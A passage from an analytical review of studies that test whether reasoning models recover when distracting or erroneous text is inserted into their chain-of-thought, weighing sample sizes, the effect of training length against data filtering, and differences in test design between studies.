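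This sample is too small to settle much, with approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlation running from −0.65 to +0.34 in mathematics and from −0.77 to +0.16 in programming. Better models might have a fairly strong tendency to recover less often, or a weak tendency to recover more often. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) found in simulations that estimates typically become stable only with samples of around 250. A study would need roughly 180 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.21, and nearly 50 for one of −0.40.

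These calculations understate the problem because they treat the models as independent. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B are both versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning, and several others share a teacher model. The programming result comes from 14 of the same 15 models as the mathematics result, so it is not an independent test of it.

The correlation also depends on which of the published scores one uses:

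| Recovery score | Models | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared questions | 15 | −0.21 |
| The same, without LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B | 13 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics, individual questions | 15 | 0.00 |
| Programming, shared questions | 14 | −0.40 |
| Programming, individual questions | 14 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics, shared questions, opening paragraph kept | 15 | −0.67 |

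The relationship in mathematics depends almost entirely on two very fragile models, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, one of which has the top score. There is no good reason to exclude them, but two cases are too few to support a general rule about strong models.

The last row is the best evidence for the headline claim. Li and Goyal repeated the mathematics test but kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace before the distraction. Average recovery rose to 86%, and the correlation with benchmark scores became strongly negative. This correlation is significant at the 1% level and hardly changes without the two most fragile models.

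However, the six models that recovered least in this version are the six with 30 billion parameters or more. Among models of similar size, score and recovery are almost unrelated, with a correlation of +0.09 for these six and −0.12 for the nine smaller models. Large models tend to score higher, and they may recover less because they are more easily distracted under these conditions or because they had some other training in common.

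When this version of the test kept the opening paragraph, AM-Thinking-32B's recovery from distractions 60% of the way through rose from 41.0% to 75.0%. Keeping the opening should have made little difference for distractions that late, because the original test had already left it in place. The two runs may have differed in some other way, so it would be unwise to base the main conclusion on this one correlation.

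Some later researchers have overstated the result. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, cite it as a case of "inverse scaling", where performance gets worse as models become more capable. Their own experiment doesn't show this pattern. They inserted plausible errors into traces for school mathematics problems, and their four models recovered between 12.4% and 14.7% of the time before any extra training. The most accurate of the four recovered slightly more often than the others. Models may rank differently under other kinds of interference, such as those in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) and *Fragile Thoughts* (2026).

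The comparison does support a weaker claim, that benchmark scores fail to predict recovery. Li and Goyal make this claim themselves when they call the two "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. It doesn't imply that raising a model's score makes it fragile, but it is still worrying for developers. Choosing the highest-scoring model would be a reasonable way to get a robust one if scores and recovery rose together closely, but the confidence intervals make a close positive relationship unlikely in either subject.

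Models that recover well in mathematics also tend to recover well in programming, so recovery scores are not too noisy to predict. Across the 14 models tested in both subjects, the rank correlation between the two scores is +0.93. Qwen3-1.7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B take the top two places in both, while AM-Thinking-32B, R1-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Qwen-32B take the bottom three. The models differ consistently, at least for this kind of distraction, and their benchmark averages give little indication of it.

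### What the comparison cannot explain

As Li and Goyal acknowledge, the 15 models differ in base model, training data and training method all at once. Comparing them therefore cannot show what makes some fragile, although a few pairs narrow the possibilities.

AM-Thinking-32B and QwQ-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B and have similar mathematics scores, 82.6% and 80.5%, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers 33.4% of the time and QwQ-32B 79.7%. Neither size nor the base model can explain this 46-point gap. It must have arisen in later training, which differed in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. One difference is that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned AM-Thinking-32B on reasoning traces before using reinforcement learning, whereas QwQ-32B's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

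Training can raise both scores and robustness, as it did for DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B. Their developers applied reinforcement learning to R1-Qwen-1.5B, each with a different set of questions. The average mathematics score rose by 7 to 8 points, and recoverability rose from 60.6% to 88.0% for DeepMath-1.5B and to 82.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B. Both models' scores and recoverability also rose in programming.

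Other models show the opposite pattern. Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-1.5B and OpenThinker3-7B on the same 1.2 million examples. The larger model scores 12.9 points higher in mathematics, but its recovery rate is 9.6 points lower. Two Qwen3 models score 81.0% and 81.1% but recover 71.8% and 87.8% of the time, respectively. The Qwen team trained the first with reinforcement learning and the second by distillation, so reinforcement learning does not reliably go with better recovery in this sample.

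The two worst models are the most relevant to data filtering, and their datasets are at opposite ends of the size range. LIMO-32B had fewer than a thousand examples, while Ji and colleagues fine-tuned AM-Thinking-32B on millions and went through them twice. Ji and colleagues also filtered their data, so their choice of examples may have had some effect. But neither a small dataset nor short training can explain why AM-Thinking-32B recovers so poorly, though one of them may explain LIMO-32B's poor recovery.

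## Does filtering cause the brittleness, or does short training?

LIMO-32B may recover badly because of the filter that chose its 817 examples, or because models usually train very little on a dataset that small. Li and Goyal's experiment with mixed and filtered datasets is relevant to this question. All four runs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B.

### Four datasets and one base model

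| Dataset | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| FULL-8K | About 8,000 | Mathematics questions of mixed difficulty, with correct traces by QwQ-32B |
| FULL-8.8K | About 8,800 | FULL-8K and LIMO combined |
| LIMO-800 | 817 | LIMO alone |
| LIMO-600 | 600 | Questions from FULL-8K at the highest difficulty level, with long traces |

Li and Goyal plotted each checkpoint's recoverability against its accuracy on MATH-500. Among checkpoints with similar accuracy, recoverability varied widely for the two small datasets but little for the two larger ones. They had suspected from LIMO-32B's poor recovery that less data would mean worse recovery, and were surprised that this was not always true.

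The paper gives no number for the size of the spread. Larger datasets made recovery more predictable, but the plot covers accuracies from about 40% to 70% and recovery rates from only about 10% to 50%, so even the steadier models failed to recover from about half or more of the distractions.

Random variation in the test probably doesn't explain the contrast, because all four models were given the same kind of test and only two gave scattered results. The LIMO examples also don't seem to do harm just by being present, since FULL-8.8K contains all of them and its checkpoints were steady. However, they make up only 9% of that dataset, so the other examples may have diluted their effect.

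The comparison between LIMO-600 and FULL-8K is the best controlled, since both draw on the same questions and the same teacher. But the two datasets differ in size as well as in difficulty and trace length. Li and Goyal did not train a model on 600 random examples from FULL-8K. If such a model had been as erratic as the one trained on LIMO-600, the filter would not be the cause. They also had no large dataset of only hard questions with long traces, which would have tested the filter without the small size.

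They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they used only one base model. With a single run per dataset, it is hard to tell random fluctuation from orderly change. Suppose a model's recovery rate climbs steadily from 20% to 45% while its accuracy stays at 60%. If recovery is plotted against accuracy, the checkpoints form a vertical streak, which looks erratic even though recovery improved at every checkpoint. Their plot shows which dataset each point comes from but not its stage of training, so a reader can't rule out this kind of steady improvement.

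### How long did the small runs last?

During fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples, adjusts its parameters once, and moves on to the next batch. With $N$ examples, $E$ passes through the data and $B$ examples per batch, the number of updates is

$$U=\frac{EN}{B}.$$

For their controlled experiments, Li and Goyal list five passes and a batch size of 64. That gives these totals:

| Dataset | Updates in five passes |
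|---|---|
| FULL-8K | 625 |
| FULL-8.8K | 689 |
| LIMO-800 | 64 |
| LIMO-600 | 47 |

If these settings applied to all four datasets, every checkpoint from the small datasets came after relatively few updates. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, rises gradually over the first tenth of a run. This warm-up takes about 62 updates for FULL-8K, and the whole LIMO-800 run would have lasted about that many.

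Another of Li and Goyal's experiments suggests that 64 updates may be too few to see what a dataset does to recovery. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from different teachers. The students' recovery rates did differ, but the gap became statistically significant only after update 300. (With a 7-billion-parameter model, it was significant throughout.)

However, the small runs may not have been this short. Li and Goyal also write that they trained each model in the filtering experiment until its benchmark performance levelled off, which could well take more than 64 updates for a 3-billion-parameter model. Fifteen passes, the number Ye and colleagues used for the later version of LIMO, would take about 190 updates at this batch size, and 500 updates would take 39 passes.

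If the small runs lasted five passes, the experiment compares early checkpoints from filtered data with mostly later ones from mixed data, and short training is a serious alternative explanation to filtering. If they lasted dozens of passes, short training is a poor explanation, though heavy repetition of the same few examples could be a good one. A list of the checkpoints with their update numbers would largely settle this.

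### The case for short training

The best evidence that early checkpoints mislead comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics questions with correct traces from a larger Qwen3 model. They made eight passes, or 640 updates, and repeated the whole run with three random seeds. These are the average scores, in per cent:

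| Updates | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 79.3 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

Between updates 10 and 20, the programming score fell by more than half while the AIME score rose by nearly 11 points. A developer watching only AIME would have seen steady progress. The programming score returned to its starting level by update 40, but the model took until about update 320 to follow instructions as well as it had before training.

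The dip was also consistent across the three runs, whose programming scores at update 20 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Large differences between neighbouring checkpoints therefore need not be random, and a researcher with one run and a few early checkpoints could easily mistake the dip for instability.

Update counts aren't exactly comparable across experiments. Ren and colleagues used batches four times as large as Li and Goyal's and a learning rate two and a half times as high. When Ren and colleagues lowered their usual learning rate to a fifth, the model still followed only 41.6% of instructions after 160 updates, far fewer than before training. So Li and Goyal's 64 updates may correspond to an even earlier stage than the table suggests.

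The length of the traces changed just as abruptly. On MATH-500, the average response grew from 1,300 tokens at update 10 to 22,700 at update 20, then shrank to 7,300 by update 40. This could distort a recoverability test, because Li and Goyal make the distraction a fifth as long as the trace it comes from. At those averages, it would be about 260 tokens at update 10 and 4,500 at update 20. When they doubled the length of the distraction, average recovery over the 15 models fell only from 51% to 47% at the four insertion points common to both tests, but for R1-Qwen-1.5B it fell from 36% to 22%. If a small model's traces are still changing length, its recovery rate could be unstable partly for this reason.

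Ren and colleagues think that a model first copies the look of long reasoning and only later learns to use it. They compare two checkpoints on the same geometry problem. At update 40, the model derives a fourth-degree equation it can't solve, writes several times that it is stuck, and runs out of tokens without trying anything simpler. At update 640, it makes an arithmetic mistake, solves the problem again by another method, finds that the answers disagree, and corrects the faulty step. This is the closest they come to testing recovery, but it is one example, and the model made the mistake itself. They did not insert distractions or measure recoverability, so the idea that it dips and then rises along with the other abilities is an extrapolation.

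More training may also not help every model. Ren and colleagues gave the same data and training to smaller Qwen3 models. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered from the dip but ended with smaller gains, and the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Li and Goyal's model, with 3 billion, is near the bottom of this range, but it did become steady when they trained it on FULL-8K.

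The choice of data also mattered when the number of updates was fixed. Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with human-written solutions to the same questions from NuminaMath. Many of these solutions were short or missing steps. After 640 updates, the programming score was 20.4%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained base model. The score recovered little or not at all from the dip, so long training did not make up for the unsuitable data. However, these solutions were worse than ordinary traces, while the complaint against LIMO is that its examples were too carefully chosen.

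### More updates or more passes?

"Short training" can mean few updates or few passes through the data. Ren and colleagues separated the two by changing the batch size so that three runs with different amounts of data all made 640 updates.

| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
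| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

The second and third runs processed the same number of examples in total, but training on 2,500 examples eight times worked much better than training on 20,000 once. The first run did better still. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its greater variety of examples, but it also used batches eight times as large and so took about eight times as much computing.

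In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found the same with much smaller datasets. They drew random subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples, with each subset containing all the smaller ones, and compared runs with equal numbers of updates. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that saw 400 examples 128 times beat one that saw 51,200 examples once, by 12 to 26 points depending on the benchmark. The subsets were random, so a small dataset can produce good accuracy without a LIMO-style filter.

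Part of the gain came from the models learning to finish their responses. After a single pass, the Olmo models finished only 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished response gives no answer, so it would also fail a recovery test. An undertrained model could therefore appear easily distracted when its real problem is failing to finish its responses.

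These results are good evidence that models trained on small datasets don't necessarily generalise badly. They are less relevant to Li and Goyal's experiment, because Ren and colleagues and Kopiczko and colleagues hold the number of updates equal and vary the number of passes. If Li and Goyal used the five-pass setting throughout, all four of their models made the same number of passes, and those trained on less data had fewer updates.

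The dip is more relevant. It reached its lowest measured point a quarter of the way through the first pass, and the programming score had recovered by halfway through that pass. The model had not yet seen any example twice, so at least the first part of the recovery came from more updates, not repetition. This favours the short-training explanation, but only if the small runs ended after 47 and 64 updates.

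If training went on for much longer, too much repetition becomes a possible cause of the brittleness. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model did best with eight passes, averaging 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128 passes and the same number of updates. But a decline like that shows up in the benchmark score, so it wouldn't by itself explain why checkpoints with similar scores recovered at different rates.

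### Differences between identical training runs

Well before reasoning models existed, researchers had seen models trained without aggressive data filtering get equal scores but behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of the model.

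The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will predict that it does. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

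The models were fairly consistent on five of the second test's six main categories. They differed widely only on the sixth, where sentences had the same words but different meanings. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well, which is now called underspecification.

Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models that relied on shared words and those that used grammar occupy separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them, so more training of the same kind would probably not move a model from one basin to another. These differences are therefore unlike the dip that Ren and colleagues observed, which went away with more training and was almost the same in every run.

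Li and Goyal's results could involve either kind of variation. Their checkpoints come from different points in one run per dataset, while the BERT models are the final models from separate runs, so the BERT study can't explain why the LIMO checkpoints varied. It does show that models with similar scores can differ greatly even when the dataset is neither small nor filtered.

### An experiment that would decide

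The missing comparison is between filtered and random subsets of the same size, trained for the same number of updates and with several seeds. FULL-8K would be a convenient source, because one teacher wrote all its traces. With batches of 64, the runs could look like this:

| Training data | Examples | Updates | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 8,000 | 625 | 5 |
| Filtered subset | 600 | 625 | 67 |
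| Random subsets | 600 | 625 | 67 |
| Full dataset, short run | 8,000 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Filtered subset, short run | 600 | 47 | 5 |
| Random subsets, short run | 600 | 47 | 5 |

Because of the formula for updates, a large and a small dataset can't match on updates, passes and batch size all at once. Filtered and random subsets of 600 examples match on all three, so any consistent difference between them must come from the selection. Researchers should draw several random subsets, in case one is unusual, and include some with traces as long as the filtered ones. Otherwise, the filtered subset would contain more text, and they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

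Each short run needs its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint saved partway through a long run may come from a period of large updates, while a short run ends after its learning rate has fallen. For this kind of comparison, Kopiczko and colleagues trained every combination of size and passes separately instead of taking checkpoints from one long run.

Every model should face the same questions and the same distractions, at a fixed length, so that changes in its own writing don't alter the test. The recoverability $R_{s,t}$ of run $s$ after $t$ updates then splits into three parts:

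$$R_{s,t}=m_t+d_s+e_{s,t}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the average over all runs on that kind of dataset at that stage, $d_s$ is a lasting difference between one run and the others, and $e_{s,t}$ is the remainder. A dip that every run shares would appear in $m_t$, differences like those among the BERT models would appear in $d_s$, and sudden changes in a single run would appear in $e_{s,t}$, along with test noise.

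Test noise can look like a real difference between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. In a recovery test with 200 independent trials and a true rate of 30%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

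The experiment would also need more seeds than usual, because it compares variation as well as averages. With five runs on each kind of subset, one standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other to reach significance at the 5% level, assuming roughly normal results. With 20 runs on each, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on 600 examples takes little compute, so 20 runs on each is realistic.

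Short training would be the likely cause if models were erratic after all the short runs, including those on the full dataset, but not after the long ones. If models trained on filtered subsets were still more erratic than those trained on random subsets after 625 updates, even among checkpoints with the same accuracy, that would be strong evidence that filtering causes the brittleness. If models trained on either kind of small subset stayed erratic while those trained on the full dataset did not, the problem would be too few different examples, and developers could not fix it by choosing a different 600.

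If Li and Goyal saved enough early checkpoints, they could begin to answer this question without training another model. They could check whether the FULL-8K model's recovery rate was just as scattered during its first 64 updates.

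## Do recovery tests measure a stable ability?

A model's recovery rate is worth explaining only if it stays roughly the same when researchers vary the details of the test. Other researchers besides Li and Goyal have inserted text into reasoning traces, and their results look hard to reconcile. One group found large losses, and bigger models did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant passages. Another found that most models almost always recovered, and that bigger models did better. In a third experiment, the benefit of size depended on the kind of error.

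### Three experiments, three answers

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six models from two other families. They inserted one of four kinds of passage at the start of the reasoning trace: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the original question, or reasoning that reached a wrong answer to the original question.

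In a separate test, the researchers showed the models a question and a passage and asked whether the passage was useful. Large models recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same passages appeared in their own traces. The largest loss across all kinds of passage was 92% of the original accuracy. When the irrelevant passage was only the first tenth of another trace, the smallest DeepSeek model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

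Smaller models also handled these short passages better than larger ones in the other two families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The s1.1 models were trained on about 1,000 selected examples, while EXAONE's developers used reinforcement learning, so the pattern is not limited to small, filtered datasets.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata reached a much more cheerful conclusion in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They let each of nine models write its own correct trace, cut it off at one of five points, and changed the latest step. They tried seven changes:

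- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- a sentence that opens a line of thought on another topic

Most models recovered nearly every time. The clear exception was the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first steps of a worked solution and asked them to finish it. False arithmetic, such as 9 × 4 = 15, lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, and a change of units lowered it by about 9. Skipped steps, false claims about what the problem's author thinks, and unnecessary remarks each lowered it by 3 points or less.

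| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues | Aravindan and Kejriwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 9 open models, 1.5 to 32 billion | 13 open and closed models, 3 billion and up |
| Questions | 2,064, whether or not the model could solve them | 1,157 that every model had solved | 100 school mathematics problems per error type |
| Text before the insertion | None | 10% to 90% of the model's own trace | Steps from a reference solution |
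| Inserted text | Short rambling, or 10% to 100% of a trace | Usually one step | Usually one false or superfluous statement |
| Score | Average accuracy | Share of questions with at least five correct answers in eight | Average accuracy |

### Position, content and scoring

The disagreement about size may be largely a matter of position. Li and Goyal tested four of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their recovery rates in mathematics change order as the distraction moves:

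| Model | At the start | After 20% | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 65.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 93.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 |

The largest model is the worst of the four when the passage is inserted at the start and the best when it is inserted after 60% of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues inserted every passage at the start, while von Recum and colleagues never inserted one before the 10% mark, so both groups could be right about the effect of size at the positions they tested. Four models is a small sample, but a rise from 21.0% to 90.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

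*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) also reports evidence that the opening words matter. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changing the first token of a trace, for example to "Let" or "To", can drastically change the length, structure and accuracy of the rest. The paper's explanation is that these models learned from a mixture of direct solutions and traces with backtracking, and have trouble choosing between the two. If so, a passage at the start may affect which style of reasoning the model adopts, as well as distracting it.

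Recovery also depends on the content of the inserted text. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which both Yang and von Recum tested, got 99.8% of logic questions right after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. But von Recum and colleagues single it out as a model that unrelated openings disrupted badly.

Their results also suggest that unrelated openings were a more general problem. In a follow-up on the logic questions, they added the word "Wait" after each insertion. When an unrelated opening was inserted 10% of the way through, this raised the recovery score by an average of 20.5 points across the models. Since no score can exceed 100%, the average without "Wait" was at most 79.5%. "Near-perfect" therefore poorly describes recovery from the intervention most like Li and Goyal's, even though the distraction was only a sentence long.

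Scoring could hide some of the remaining failures. If a model has the same probability $p$ of recovering on every attempt, its chance of getting at least five right out of eight is

$$M(p)=\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}.$$

Majority scoring exaggerates the difference between good and fragile models. It turns an 80% recovery rate into a score of 94%, and a 30% rate into 6%. The effect is smaller if a model's failures are concentrated on a few questions, because the model will then get most of the others right with or without majority scoring.

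Von Recum's tests and Li and Goyal's both included QwQ-32B, which allows a more direct comparison. When wrong steps were inserted into logic problems, it did as well as EXAONE, scoring 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. With Li and Goyal's distractions, it recovered only 79.7% of the time. Its rate was 53.0% when the distraction came at the start but averaged 86.4% over the four later positions, and $M(0.864)$ is about 98%. Position and scoring could together account for nearly all of the gap, although the questions and the inserted text also differed.

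The length of the distraction probably matters fairly little for QwQ-32B. When Li and Goyal doubled it, QwQ's average score at the positions common to both tests fell by only 3 points. Scores fell for nine of the 15 models and stayed about the same or rose for the other six. Three small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family lost the most, 10 to 14 points. However, Li and Goyal did not test a one-sentence distraction, so the first few hundred words could cause most of the damage.

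### Losing track of the question

In all these tests, the original question stays in the prompt, so a model can refer back to it at any time, but it has to do so without being told. Li and Goyal's test may therefore partly measure whether a model keeps track of which question it is answering.

Recovery rates seem to depend on how the test is set up. When the test kept the model's first paragraph, where the model usually restates the question, LIMO-32B's recovery rate rose from 29.3% to 56.8%, and R1-Qwen-1.5B's from 60.6% to 89.5%.

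The restatement cannot explain the whole improvement, because R1-Qwen-1.5B also gained 22 to 28 points at the later positions, where both versions of the test kept the restatement. With distractions 80% of the way through, 11 of the 15 models did worse in the new run, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0%. Averaged over all the models, recovery rose by 28.6 points at the start and by 7.0 points at the other four positions. The 7.0-point rise reflects other causes, so subtracting it from 28.6 gives a rough estimate of about 22 points for the restatement's contribution.

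That is still a large effect, and failures in Yang's experiment point to the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the right question but made a mistake. They also read 30 successes. In 16, the model noticed during its reasoning that it was on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its final reply, and in five it reached the right answer by luck.

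Something similar happens without any distraction. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a "lost in thought" effect, in which models become worse at finding information in the prompt after reasoning for a while. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retrieved the right value 80.6% of the time when it only had to look it up. After some reasoning, this fell to 40.7%, even though the researchers had inserted the exact words that came before the value, so the model only needed to copy what followed.

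A model that loses track of the question has failed, since the user gets an answer to something else. But a low score on Li and Goyal's test doesn't show that a model is bad at finding mistakes in its reasoning about the right question. The model in the carbon-14 example did check its arithmetic.

The ranking of models is fairly stable for distractions of this kind. Li and Goyal repeated the test with distractions written by five other models, and 14 of the 15 scores moved by less than 5 points. The rank correlation between the new and original scores is 0.99. The correlation is lower, at 0.79, between the original scores and those with the first paragraph kept, and about 0.80 between scores for distractions at the start and distractions after 60%. LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B are the bottom two in all of these rankings, so their weakness does not depend on where Li and Goyal put the text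 or which model wrote it. Neither von Recum nor Aravindan and Kejriwal tested these two models, so it is unknown whether they would also struggle with a wrong step in a proof.

### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues think models recover largely by expressing doubt, in phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each insertion. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after irrelevant or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt than those that did not.

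Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten traces contained the same steps, but only 6.8% of their sentences expressed doubt. The model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. Of the seven interventions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. This is surprising if a trace is just a list of logical steps, since paraphrasing was meant to leave the logic unchanged.

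Paraphrasing may have changed some of the logic, though. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals, it rated 93% as equivalent in mathematics and 92% in logic. The remaining 7% or 8% could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Besides the amount of doubt, a paraphrase also changes many other things, such as sentence length and vocabulary.

Adding "Wait" is a better test of whether doubt causes recovery, because it changes only one word. On the logic questions, it added 20.5 points after unrelated openings, but only 3.0 points after early paraphrases and at most about 1 point after wrong steps or false facts. In the last two cases, at least the larger models had little room to improve.

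Yang and colleagues tried a similar phrase, "But wait, let me think again", and found nearly the reverse. The phrase raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after full-length solutions that were wrong or that answered an altered question, but by only 2 to 13 points after other passages. Even with the larger gains, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. The wrong solutions in this experiment were complete and ended in an answer, so the models had far more to undo than a single false step.

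To recover, a model also has to doubt the right thing. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only rechecked details of the irrelevant problem. Li and Goyal's distractions may encourage this, because they follow the word "Wait", which makes the model's own correct work look like the mistake. In the experiments that added "Wait" after the inserted text, the word cast doubt on that text instead.

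*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting an expression of low confidence, written as a percentage, steered four older models away from errors in the text that followed. But the models rarely detected errors on their own, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known. These results suggest that inserting doubt can start a recovery, but the model still has to work out what went wrong.

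Recovering also takes extra text. Von Recum and colleagues measured these changes in trace length, excluding the inserted passage. The median is across the nine models.

| Intervention | Median change | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +8% | +404% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | −44% | +331% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +16% | +390% |
| Unrelated opening | +35% | +35% | +441% |
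| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +167% | +625% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote several times as much after every intervention, even a correct step, so dealing with errors can't explain all the extra length. Its results also distort the averages. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, but the mean length rose by 28%.

Most models needed few extra tokens to recover from a wrong step, but many to recover from a paragraph of irrelevant text. This matters for tests that limit response length, such as Li and Goyal's, because a model could run out of tokens before it recovers.

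### Surviving an error without correcting it

Aravindan and Kejriwal's results make it even harder to treat recovery as one ability. They measured robustness as accuracy with an error divided by accuracy without it, and compared it with model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 0.194 rise in robustness to false arithmetic. The rise was 0.065 for changes of unit, about 0.03 for skipped steps and for false claims, and almost zero for superfluous remarks.

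The exact slopes depend on guessed model sizes, because the makers of the closed models do not publish them. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion parameters for a small closed model and 2 trillion for a large one. But the trend for arithmetic is also clear in Mistral's open models. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% in the model with 3 billion parameters, from 98% to 69% in the one with 8 billion, and from 97% to 89% in the one with 675 billion.

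Some of the other results are less informative than they look. In the examples of superfluous remarks, the partial solution already contains the final answer, so a model can succeed by copying it, which is much easier than returning to an unfinished problem after a long digression. Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many questions did not specify a unit for the answer, so a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong because the reference answer was in minutes.

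The models also received the faulty steps as a partial solution to complete, and some treated them that way. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, pointed out a "typo" in the partial solution and recalculated. Models may be more willing to correct text that they take to be someone else's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), nine models saw wrong statements either as their own earlier reasoning or as tool output, and they corrected the statements more often when they saw them as tool output. A good score on Aravindan and Kejriwal's test may therefore overstate how well a model would recover from the same error in its own trace.

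A model can reach the correct final answer without detecting the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates three outcomes. The model may correct the altered step, follow it to a wrong answer, or ignore it and continue as if it weren't there. Marking only the final answer does not distinguish correcting the step from ignoring it. The distinction is not always clear anyway, since a model may use the right number later without mentioning the wrong one.

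A model can easily ignore a bad step if it never needed the written steps. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), general-purpose models often don't need them on simple tasks, including the school mathematics problems that Aravindan and Kejriwal used. Fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer for GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and several others, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics. Two models with the same recovery score may therefore have reached their answers in different ways, and one that ignored its written steps might do much worse on a problem too hard to solve without them.

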